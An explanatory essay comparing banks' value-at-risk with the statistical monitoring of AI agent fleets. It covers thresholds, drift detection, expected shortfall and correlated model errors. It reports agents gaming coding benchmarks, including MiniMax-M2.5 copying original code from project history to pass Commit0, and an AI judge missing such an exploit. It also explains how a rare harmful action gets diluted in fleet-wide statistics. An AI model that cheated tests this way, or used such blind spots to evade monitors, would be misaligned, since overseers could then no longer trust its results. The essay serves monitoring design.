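# Value-at-Risk Failures and the Statistical Monitoring of AI Agents

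## Value-at-risk and the statistical monitoring of AI agents

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1 in 100. Banks built their daily control of trading risk around it during the 1990s, and regulators then let them use it to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. VaR described ordinary days well but gave little warning of the losses of 2007 and 2008. A bank could also lower its VaR without lowering its risk.

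Organisations that run many AI agents now monitor them in a similar way. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools to search files, run code, send messages or place orders. Nobody at a firm with thousands of agents (its fleet) can read everything they do, so engineers log the agents' activity, learn from the log what normal behaviour looks like, and set software to raise an alert when a statistic moves too far from normal. This is aggregate monitoring, which tracks statistics computed over many agent actions without judging each action by itself. VaR and agent monitoring are similar enough that VaR's record may hold warnings for people who build agent monitors, though how far it does depends on the mechanics of each.

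### VaR as a quantile

Let L be the loss on a portfolio over the next day, with gains counted as negative losses. For a confidence level α, such as 99%, VaR is the smallest amount ℓ for which the chance of losing more than ℓ is no greater than 1 − α:

VaR(α) = min { ℓ : P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α }

*Value at Risk (A)*, a Columbia Business School teaching note (Glasserman, 1999), defines VaR as a percentile of a portfolio's profit and loss over some horizon. A VaR figure is meaningless without its horizon and probability. For example, a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means there is a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million within a day.

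Take an invented trading desk with a record of 500 daily results, about two years of trading. Sort the days from worst to best, and suppose that the seven largest losses, in millions of dollars, are these:

14.2, 9.8, 8.1, 7.4, 6.9, 6.3, 6.1

The other 493 days run from smaller losses up to the best gain. One per cent of 500 is 5, so the 99% VaR is the loss that exactly five days exceeded, which is $6.3 million. Any lower figure would be too low, because losses exceeded it on at least six days, and six in 500 is 1.2%. Some practitioners use the fifth-worst day instead, or a point between the two. If tomorrow is drawn from the same distribution as those 500 days, the desk has about 1 chance in 100 of losing more than $6.3 million.

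An exception is a day when the actual loss is larger than the VaR forecast. A correct 99% forecast should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A bank can check its model by counting them, which is called backtesting. Expected shortfall is a separate measure, the average loss on the worst 1% of days.

Banks usually calculate VaR in one of three ways. In historical simulation, they apply past daily market moves to their current positions and read off the percentile, as in the example. In the normal method, they assume that results are normally distributed, estimate the standard deviation, and multiply it by a factor set by the confidence level. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random market scenarios from a model, revalues the portfolio in each, and sorts the results to find the percentile.

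The multiplier in the normal method is about 1.65 for a 95% VaR and 2.33 for a 99% VaR. If the invented desk's results average zero with a standard deviation of $2.5 million, this method gives a 99% VaR of $5.8 million, half a million below the figure from the sorted list. Glasserman considered the normal assumption a reasonable approximation for stocks and currencies but quite unsuitable for options, whose returns are often lopsided.

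### From an internal report to a capital rule

*History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces the idea of value-at-risk (VaR), which predates the name, to portfolio theory and to the capital requirements of American securities firms. In 1980 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, set those requirements to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer during a 30-day liquidation. Holton regards this rule as a rudimentary VaR.

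Banks turned to value-at-risk (VaR) because they needed a way to combine risks across trading desks. By the 1980s each desk measured risk in ways suited to its own instruments, so no one could add the oil desk's sensitivity to crude prices to the currency desk's sensitivity to the yen. In the late 1980s J.P. Morgan addressed this with a firm-wide system. Each day its trading units e-mailed their sensitivities to several hundred risk factors. The bank combined these with a table of how the factors had varied together, updated every quarter, to calculate the standard deviation of the whole portfolio and a one-day 95% VaR.

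Managers used VaR for reporting. According to Holton, from 1990 it appeared beside profits and losses in a paper that went to the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting in New York and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. Other banks later included VaR in their published accounts. Chase's 1998 annual report, which Glasserman quotes, gave the one-day loss that the bank estimated it had a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding. The report presented VaR as a measure of risk "in an everyday environment", with stress tests for abnormal markets. Goldman Sachs preferred to report a loss that it expected to exceed about once a year, a daily probability of 0.4%. Its researchers called this "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable" and said explicitly that it was not a worst case.

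Firms also used VaR to set trading limits. J.P. Morgan had previously relied on a cumbersome set of nominal limits, which cap the gross size of a position whatever its estimated risk. A VaR limit caps the estimated risk instead. A trader with a VaR limit of $2 million may hold a large position in a stable bond or a much smaller one in a volatile share, and may add to a position if a hedge lowers the combined VaR. Holton cites a 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers in which 30% used VaR to support their limits and another 10% planned to.

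In October 1994, as *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) recounts, J.P. Morgan's risk management group gave its method away in a fifty-page technical document, along with data on volatilities and correlations. The package, called RiskMetrics, became the benchmark for measuring financial risk. Holton does not think it was a technical advance, since most of what it described was already common practice. RiskMetrics made VaR known outside the trading floors when a run of derivatives losses had frightened company boards.

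The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, made VaR a basis for capital requirements. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms. A bank with an approved model had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding sixty business days. The rules took effect at the start of 1998.

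Multiplying the invented desk's one-day figure of $6.3 million by the square root of ten gives a ten-day figure of $19.9 million. This shortcut works when days are independent and equally volatile. If the figure held steady for sixty days, the charge would be about $60 million.

Many banks objected to the factor of three, some because they considered their models already precise. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision kept it because capital had to last through long stretches of bad markets. The Committee also listed weaknesses in the models, including that extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution allows and that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. The new rules still appealed to banks because VaR gave credit for diversification, whereas the older rules had charged a fixed percentage on each type of asset and added up the charges.

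### How an agent monitor works

No single system dominates agent monitoring the way RiskMetrics dominated market risk measurement, but published designs follow much the same steps. This section uses three of them as examples. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe a framework for governing agents while they run. The researchers work at Barclays in model risk management, the part of a bank that checks its quantitative models, but the views are their own. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, issues guidance to customers who run agents. Hodoscope, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, compares groups of agents after they have run.

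Monitoring starts with a log. Ordinary software monitoring records things like response times and failed requests. An agent log needs more, and AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* lists reasoning steps, tool calls, memory operations and handoffs between agents. MI9 sorts entries into cognitive events (the agent sets a goal or reads its memory), action events (it calls a tool or requests access) and coordination events (it messages another agent, creates a sub-agent or escalates to a human). Each entry also records the agent's identity and risk tier. How much a firm can log depends on the agent framework it uses. Some frameworks expose all three kinds of event, while simpler ones mostly expose actions.

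Software then turns the log into statistics, some of which are plain rates and averages. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* lists reasoning rounds per task, how often an agent picks each tool, and the shares of cases it escalates and tasks it completes. The right choice depends on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives the examples of outgoing e-mails for a customer-support agent, commands executed for a coding agent and query volume for a data-analysis agent. MI9 also records whole distributions, such as the proportions in which an agent uses its tools, and features of the order in which events occur.

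The monitor uses these statistics to build a baseline, the record of past behaviour that it treats as normal. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for an agent that its developers are still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one. AWS's reason is that an agent's normal work changes, so a monitor whose baseline was fixed on the day of deployment would eventually flag every day as abnormal.

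MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal because an agent uses different tools to write a report than to reconcile accounts. When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and the outside context fit the declaration. Because a new agent has no history, MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals if there are any. Otherwise, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulate.

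A threshold is the value of the statistic at which an alert goes off or an action stops. A common way to set one for a single number is to count standard deviations from the baseline average. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. This advice concerns cost metrics, such as the tokens (units of text) an agent uses per session, and AWS does not extend it to behaviour in general.

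Suppose an agent's sessions average 40,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 6,000. The warning line is 52,000 and the critical line is 58,000. If session lengths followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary sessions would cross the warning line by chance, and about 1 in 740 would cross the critical line. A 99% VaR under the normal method uses 2.33 standard deviations, which falls between the two lines. The same AWS page also gives cruder starting points, including five times the session average for runaway reasoning and three times the baseline rate for bursts of tool calls.

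A whole distribution needs a different yardstick, and MI9 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the baseline proportions P and the recent ones Q, and let M be their average. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

with the sums taken over the categories. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If an agent's tool calls used to be 70% reads, 25% searches and 5% writes, and are now 50%, 25% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.065. Whether that deserves an alert depends on how much the proportions normally wobble, so MI9 computes its statistics over a sliding window of recent activity and adapts its thresholds to past variance.

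MI9 applies the Mann-Whitney U test to continuous quantities such as response time. The test pools old and recent values, ranks them, and checks whether the recent ones rank higher or lower than chance would explain. The aim in each case is to detect drift, a gradual or lasting shift of behaviour away from the baseline.

An alert can lead to anything from a note on a dashboard to the agent's removal. AWS recommends sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review and security anomalies to immediate escalation. For the most severe cases, its containment guidance calls for software to save a copy of the agent's memory and pending operations, revoke its credentials and notify dependent systems so that they can switch to a fallback.

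MI9 is less likely to act on drift alone and treats it as one risk factor among several. It has four levels of containment: closer monitoring with human checkpoints, a block on new plans, the removal of certain tools, and isolation in a simulated environment where tool calls have no outside effect. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent's goal is still "portfolio optimization" but its position sizes have drifted. The response is closer monitoring and a cap on position size until a person has reviewed the change.

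In tests, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. This is weak evidence about live fleets because language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the outcomes. The figure also covers all six components of the framework, several of which enforce explicit rules rather than detect drift. Wang and colleagues call for validation in production.

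### Comparing groups of agents

The baseline need not be an agent's own past. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare one group of agents with others, for instance several models at work on the same tasks. Their tool splits each agent's record into single actions, and a language model rewrites every action as a two-line summary without project-specific names, so that two searches for a function in different codebases look the same. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a further step places them on a flat map where similar actions lie close together. For each group g, Hodoscope estimates the density f of its actions at every point p of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

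Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f at p over the other groups

Where Δ is high, group g does something the other groups rarely do. Hodoscope colours the region red, and a person clicks on a few points to see what the actions were. The software only affects what the reviewer sees first, and does not raise alarms or classify actions as problematic.

In the Commit0 benchmark, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. On this benchmark, the map showed a cluster unique to MiniMax-M2.5, a model that had been searching the project's stored history and copying the original code. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

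Hodoscope saved reviewers the most work where misconduct was rare. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, 1.1% of actions in the target group were clear-cut cheating. A reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would find the first case at about the fourth action, compared with the ninety-first in random order. The method needs a comparison group that behaves better, because the signal fades if every group misbehaves equally. Zhong and colleagues also caution that misconduct in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

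### Action-level review

The alternative to statistical monitoring is action-level review, in which a person, a fixed rule or another language model judges a single agent action before or after it takes effect. MI9 includes fixed rules of this kind alongside its drift detector. In one example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of an agent initiating it, or the system registers a violation. The rule needs no baseline, so it applies in full to an agent's first transfer, however common or rare transfers are in the fleet.

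Such a rule does require someone to have thought of transfers beforehand. A language model as judge is more flexible than a rule, but it can miss what nobody has told it to look for. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to judge an action in which an agent consulted a project's history in a way that exposed the answer to its task. The judge passed it as "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only after it was given a report that described the exploit. One action and one judge is little evidence of how often such misses happen.

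The two approaches can be combined. The same researchers added six examples of cheating found by Hodoscope to the instructions of several judges, and the weaker judges improved. GPT-4o-mini's AUC, the chance that it rates a random dishonest run as more suspicious than a random honest one, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. The AUC of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, perhaps because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

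### The parts side by side

VaR belongs with aggregate monitoring in this division, because a risk manager who reads the figure at the end of the day has not examined any trade. The parts of the two systems correspond fairly closely, except that a bank checks both the forecast and the actual loss. A trader breaches a VaR limit when the forecast exceeds it, before any money is lost, while an exception occurs when the day's actual loss exceeds the forecast. An agent monitor usually has a single threshold, and crossing it sets off the alert.

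| | Value-at-risk | Aggregate monitoring of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Portfolio of positions | Fleet of agents |
| Quantity | Daily loss | Behaviour statistic, such as tool calls per hour |
| Record of the past | Market data, at least one year under the 1996 rules | Baseline, two to four weeks in AWS's guidance |
| Line | VaR limit | Threshold |
| Signal | Exception | Alert |

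## What a single figure for a whole fleet leaves out

VaR and a fleet-wide alert rate each reduce many outcomes to one number, which leaves out how bad the worst outcomes are and whether they happen together. Better data would not fix this, because even a bank that knew the exact probability of every loss would omit both if it reported only its VaR.

### Severity

*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) compares two portfolios worth €1,000 each. Portfolio A consists of options that the holder has bought. It can lose at most €100, and does so in each of the worst 5% of cases. Portfolio B includes futures that the holder has sold, and losses on those have no upper limit. The holder can choose the size of the futures position so that B's 95% VaR is also €100. B then loses €100 or more in the worst 5% of cases, but a risk manager who looks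 only at VaR would judge the portfolios equally risky.

People often describe VaR as the most a portfolio can lose in the worst 5% of cases. As Acerbi and colleagues point out, it is the least the portfolio can lose in those cases. They propose reporting the average of the worst cases instead, which is expected shortfall:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

The integral adds up the VaR at every confidence level stricter than α, and the division turns the total into an average. For a list of daily results, the formula gives the average loss over the worst days, which at 99% confidence are the worst 1%. The invented trading desk from the previous section had 500 days on record, so its worst 1% is the five days with losses of 14.2, 9.8, 8.1, 7.4 and 6.9 million dollars. Its 99% expected shortfall is $9.3 million, compared with a VaR of $6.3 million.

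If the worst day had cost $142 million instead of $14.2 million, the VaR would still be $6.3 million, because exactly five days would still exceed it, but expected shortfall would rise to $34.8 million. Banking regulators later adopted expected shortfall in place of VaR, but it is hard to estimate. In this example, one day out of 500 accounts for four-fifths of the figure, and a record that missed that day would contain no sign that such a loss was possible.

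### Dilution in a large fleet

A VaR figure is at least in dollars. Many agent statistics only count, so severity never enters them.

Suppose a fleet performs 100,000 actions a day and software flags 1% of them, or about 1,000. If the flags are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31.5. One more flagged action raises the rate from 1.000% to 1.001%, which is about 0.03 standard errors. Reaching a warning line two standard deviations above the average would take about 63 extra flags in a day. A flagged action adds one to the count whether the agent deleted a customer database or repeated a search too many times.

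A single flagged action becomes harder to detect in the overall flag rate as the fleet grows. With n actions and a flag rate p, one extra flag moves the rate by 1/√(np(1 − p)) standard errors, so a hundred times as many actions makes the effect a tenth as large. Smaller batches help, but at a 1% flag rate, one extra flag moves the rate by two standard errors only if the batch has about 25 actions. Monitoring batches that small is close to reviewing actions one at a time.

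A firm could instead imitate expected shortfall by scoring every action for harm and averaging the worst 1%. Suppose an ordinary flagged action scores 1 and the deleted database scores 10,000. The deletion would raise the average over the day's worst 1,000 actions from 1 to about 11, enough to cross almost any threshold. Scoring is difficult because, while a bank can read the loss on most positions from market prices, a firm running agents needs a person, rule or model to judge that the deletion was worse than the repeated search. Making that judgement already means reviewing individual actions.

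An average can also hide failures when some tasks are much harder than others. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, argue that averages mostly reflect the frequent, easy cases, while the serious failures occur in the rare, hard ones. Their example is a system with a mean accuracy of 87%. Such a system could get 95% right on routine tasks, which make up nine-tenths of the work, and 15% right on the complex remainder. If accuracy on the complex tasks then fell to 5%, the average would drop by only one point, to 86%.

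Boston and colleagues argue this in their introduction but do not test it. Their experiment addresses a related problem, which is what happens to a few serious findings among thousands of minor ones. They generated 120 bundles of documents for an audit task that involves searching for liabilities a company has left out of its accounts. Each bundle held ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other 100 contained one planted error, such as a quantity that differed between two documents. An early-stage agent system processed the 100 error bundles, a clean copy of each, and the 20 clean bundles, for a total of 220 runs. The researchers knew the system had two integration faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the step that should have cross-checked documents received none.

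Eight monitors checked the runs. Two applied fixed rules, and the other six flagged results that lay two or three standard deviations from the average. Of their 10,453 combined findings, 10,057 came from one monitor, which the invoice fault set off about 46 times in every run. The monitors fired in the same pattern whether or not a run contained a planted error, although the researchers had expected the variation between runs to separate the two groups.

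Boston and colleagues assigned each monitor a severity level in advance and sent people only the 243 findings from the "critical" monitors. Hidden files in the test set-up caused 220 of these by doubling the number of documents the monitor expected. The other 23 came from runs in which the system extracted unusually little from the documents compared with other runs. Without the severity levels, a reviewer would have had to find those 23 among more than 10,000 minor findings. The paper does not trace any of the 23 to a wrong audit result, and one unfinished system working on synthetic documents is weak evidence about fleets in service. Still, the sorting worked only because people had decided beforehand which monitors mattered, since the counts alone could not show this.

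### Risks that do not add up

A bank wants to combine the risks of its desks, and a firm wants to combine the risks of its teams of agents. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have before anyone relies on it, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Three are fairly uncontroversial. A position that always loses more should count as riskier, doubling a position should double its risk, and adding cash should lower the risk by the amount of cash. The remaining property is subadditivity:

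ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Here ρ is the measure of risk, and X and Y are two positions. The condition is that the risk of the combined position is never greater than the sum of the two separate risks.

VaR can break this rule with two ordinary loans. The loans are independent, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Because 4% is less than 5%, the 95% VaR of each loan is zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above 5%, while the chance that both fail is only 0.16%. The 95% VaR of the pair is therefore 100, although the VaRs of the separate loans add up to zero.

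Unlike VaR, expected shortfall is lower for the pair than for the two loans added together. The worst 5% of cases for one loan consist of the 4% in which it fails and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. The same calculation for the pair gives 103.2, well below the sum of 160. A lender with 100 to place who wanted to minimise VaR would put it all into one loan, for a VaR of zero, rather than split it between two, for a VaR of 50. Minimising expected shortfall would lead the lender to split the money, since expected shortfall is 80 for the single loan and 51.6 for the split.

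When losses follow a normal distribution, VaR is subadditive at the levels banks use, which is why textbook examples rarely reveal the problem. Acerbi and colleagues credit the distribution rather than VaR, since under it risk measures such as VaR are proportional to the standard deviation, which is subadditive. They were more concerned that banks without a firm-wide system often added up the VaRs of their separate desks, even though the true firm-wide figure can be larger than that sum.

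Some researchers dispute that a risk measure should always be subadditive. If a regulator sets capital with a subadditive measure, two firms may need less capital after merging than they held separately. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, show that the merger can then raise the risk of a shortfall. They propose an extra condition to prevent this, which VaR satisfies at a suitably chosen confidence level. This is a serious objection when setting a merged company's capital, but it does not make the sum of separate VaRs a reliable upper limit on the combined VaR.

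The loan example also applies to teams of agents. Suppose ten teams each have a 4% chance of a serious incident on any day, independently of one another. Each team can truthfully report a 95% VaR of zero incidents. But the chance that at least one team has an incident is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, so the firm has one on about a third of days.

### Common failure

Unlike those teams, real agents are often not independent. In a common failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, a tool or an input. The cause might be a bad model update, a corrupted software package that every agent installs, or a prompt injection, which is text, planted in a web page or document, that an agent mistakes for instructions.

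Two fleets of 1,000 agents can have the same failure rate, with each agent failing on 0.1% of days, even if the failures are independent in one fleet and all caused by a single shared fault in the other. In the fleet with the shared fault, all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in a thousand.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
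| 99% VaR, in failures | 4 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall, in failures | 4.4 | 100 |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Both fleets have the same average, so they look identical on a dashboard that reports it. Their VaRs differ, but rank the fleets in the wrong order. The fleet that will one day fail all at once has a VaR of zero, because such a failure happens on fewer than 1 in 100 days.

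Even a small shared fault can make large simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose that only 1% of each agent's failures come from the shared fault and the other 99% are independent. All 1,000 agents then fail together about once in 100,000 days, which is still about ninety times as likely as a day with ten failures in the fully independent fleet. An engineer who investigated a hundred failures in the mixed fleet and found ninety-nine unrelated causes would have good reason to call the failures independent, but would then underestimate the chance that many agents fail on the same day.

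### The floor under a fleet's tail risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this into a theorem. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They write the harm from agent k in one episode of work as

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

J is a common shock. It has size M with probability p and is zero otherwise. The factor a_k is how strongly the shock affects agent k, and ξ_k is the harm from the agent's own independent mistakes, with mean μ. The theorem assumes that a_k averages 1 across the fleet and that the shock is rare enough to fit inside the tail, meaning that p is no greater than 1 − α. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent then approaches

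M p/(1 − α) + μ

Expected harm is only M p + μ. The gap between the two is the part of the risk that remains however large the fleet is.

The proof starts from the law of large numbers. In a large enough fleet, the independent mistakes average out to μ, so only the shock still varies. Expected shortfall then averages over the worst 1 − α of episodes, which include every episode with a shock. If shocks make up 3% of episodes and the tail is the worst 5%, the tail average includes three-fifths of a full shock.

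In the paper's illustration, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and α is 95%, so expected harm is 0.18 and the floor is 0.75. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents over 400,000 episodes, and expected shortfall settled at 0.752. Without the shock, expected shortfall fell towards the mean as the fleet grew. The 95% VaR of a very large fleet with these numbers is 0.15, which is lower than the average harm, because the shock happens in fewer than 5% of episodes.

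Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If a shock hits every agent, and its probability does not depend on the number of agents, then adding agents does not dilute it. The useful results are the size of the gap, which is a little over three times expected harm in the illustration, and the formula for how the gap changes with p. The parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating them to real deployments as the central open problem. Nobody has published a measured value of p for a working fleet.

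The paper also models agents that influence one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the floor grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.6 it rises from 0.75 to 1.875. More surprisingly, even if every agent runs a different model and nothing is shared, the agents' behaviour moves together when they defer to one another more under stress than in calm conditions. With λ rising from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful, expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with expected harm of 0.173.

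The idea that real agents defer more under stress is a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested. Nagaraj and Lee cite herding experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models without special instructions followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. That suggests a low λ in ordinary conditions. However, agents told to maximise profit began to copy one another when it was profitable.

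Faults can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose each agent has a technical connection to c others on average, and a compromise passes along each connection with probability q. The product cq is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent infects. Outbreaks die out if the ratio is below 1, but if it is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a large share of the fleet, about 80% when the ratio is 2. Splitting that fleet into four equal, isolated parts limits the damage from a single starting point to about 20% of the fleet.

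Messages also count towards the ratio, because a compromised agent can persuade another to act. In the paper's example, technical connections alone give a safe ratio of 0.8, but persuasion adds 0.4, and at 1.2 an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded into a harmful act then spreads the compromise by both routes. If it could only pass on the persuasion, the fleet would stay below the critical point with the same numbers.

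A shared weakness, contagion and mutual deference all make a fleet's average swing more than it would if the agents were independent. Nagaraj and Lee note that aggregate data alone cannot show which of these is responsible. They recommend that a firm's register of agents record what each one depends on. They consider two agents with the same permissions a safer pair if they run on different base models than if they share one.

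### Do different models fail together?

How much safer a fleet is when it uses several models depends on whether their faults are independent. Suppose a firm splits the fleet from the illustration equally between two models, each with its own 3% chance of a shock. If the shocks are independent, the floor falls from 0.75 to 0.66. With ten such models, it falls to about 0.32. If the shocks coincide, the floor stays at 0.75. Several research groups have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but on test questions rather than harmful actions.

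The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so if errors were random, two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time. They did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

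Buying from a different company helped only a little. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by about seven percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by about eight. Pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated link, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

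A correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent models. If n models have errors with an average correlation of r, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to 15 small models that estimated rough quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth 1.65 independent answers, while thirty from one model were worth about 1.1. However large n becomes, the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 1.7 here.

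Studies of other kinds of task have found similar figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. By a related calculation, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used cases with no single correct answer, so it measured agreement instead of error. Its sixteen models had the diversity of 1.69 independent voices, compared with 1.43 for one model run repeatedly.

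Taking a vote among models can even give worse results than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and could outvote a model that was right.

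Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract many models even if they share no specific defect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair with a baseline, the rate at which the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This correction matters less to a firm that runs agents than to a researcher who wants to know why two models resemble each other, because the firm's agents still fail together whatever the reason.

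Extending these results from test questions to shocks is harder, because the studies measure everyday mistakes and nobody knows whether rare, damaging faults overlap more or less than those do. The floor is sensitive to that overlap. In the fleet split between two models, if a shock to one coincides with a shock to the other 60% of the time, days with any shock make up 4.2% of the total. All of them fit inside the worst 5%, and the floor is back at 0.75. The split makes some bad days half as bad but also makes bad days more frequent, so the average over the tail is unchanged.

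The source of the fault probably matters more than any general correlation. Running half the fleet on a second model should protect that half from a botched update or an outage at the first model's supplier, because those faults are tied to a particular version of a particular model. It should help much less against an error that both models learned from similar training data. It may not help at all against a corrupted tool or a false entry in a database that every agent reads.

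Shared errors also affect the monitor when it is a language model. Kim and colleagues used the answers of strong models to grade weaker ones and found that every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The bias was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. A firm that runs its agents and their reviewer on the same model should therefore expect the reviewer to approve some of the errors the whole fleet shares. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

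## Baselines learned from quiet periods

A bank estimates the distribution of its losses from past records, as a firm does for its agents' behaviour. The accuracy of both estimates depends on how closely the present resembles those records. Comparing the present with a baseline can give useful warning if trouble builds up gradually from a stable starting point.

### Early warnings

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, reports a test of two monitors on a simulated group of agents. The agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of which was prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and the other compared the proportions of all eight kinds with a fixed baseline, using the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as MI9. Each monitor saw 400 decisions per step,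 and the researchers set both thresholds so that at most 5% of normal runs would cause a false alarm. In half of the 200 runs, behaviour drifted until more than 10% of actions were prohibited, which counted as a violation. The baseline comparison raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the count.

However, the researchers designed the drift in two stages. For 70 steps only the mix of permitted actions changed, and after that the prohibited share began to climb. The count could not detect the drift during the first stage, so the size of the lead mostly reflects how long the researchers made that stage. The agents were also simple formulas, not language models. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim only that the comparison warns earlier when harmless-looking changes come before harmful ones, and they note that it can miss harms that leave the proportions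 unchanged.

At Goldman Sachs in late 2006, small losses came before large ones. *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* describes how the mortgage business began to lose money day after day that December as the bank marked its holdings down to market prices. Viniar, the chief financial officer, read the profit and loss figures every day, and he called a meeting of traders, managers and risk staff. They reached no firm view of where the market was going, but they decided to get "closer to home", which meant selling or hedging mortgage positions. The positions were within the bank's risk limits, so the limits alone would not have forced a change.

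Viniar was defending the bank, and other evidence complicates his account. The hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists e-mails from December 2006 about the meeting, which supports the timing. But an internal e-mail from February 2007, listed by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, describes the mortgage desk as "net short", meaning it stood to gain from falling prices, so Goldman had done more than cut its risk. It also lost money on residential mortgage products in 2008. Still, a run of unusual results prompted the bank to act months before the worst of the crisis. This worked because prices fell gradually at first and someone with the authority to act was reading the figures.

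### A record with no crisis in it

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) compared the daily 99% VaR forecasts of five large US banks with their actual trading results. The data began in the early 2000s for most of the banks and ran through the financial crisis, which the economists dated from June 2007. The banks calculated VaR from one to five years of market data, about three on average. In mid-2007, the previous three years of data came almost entirely from calm markets.

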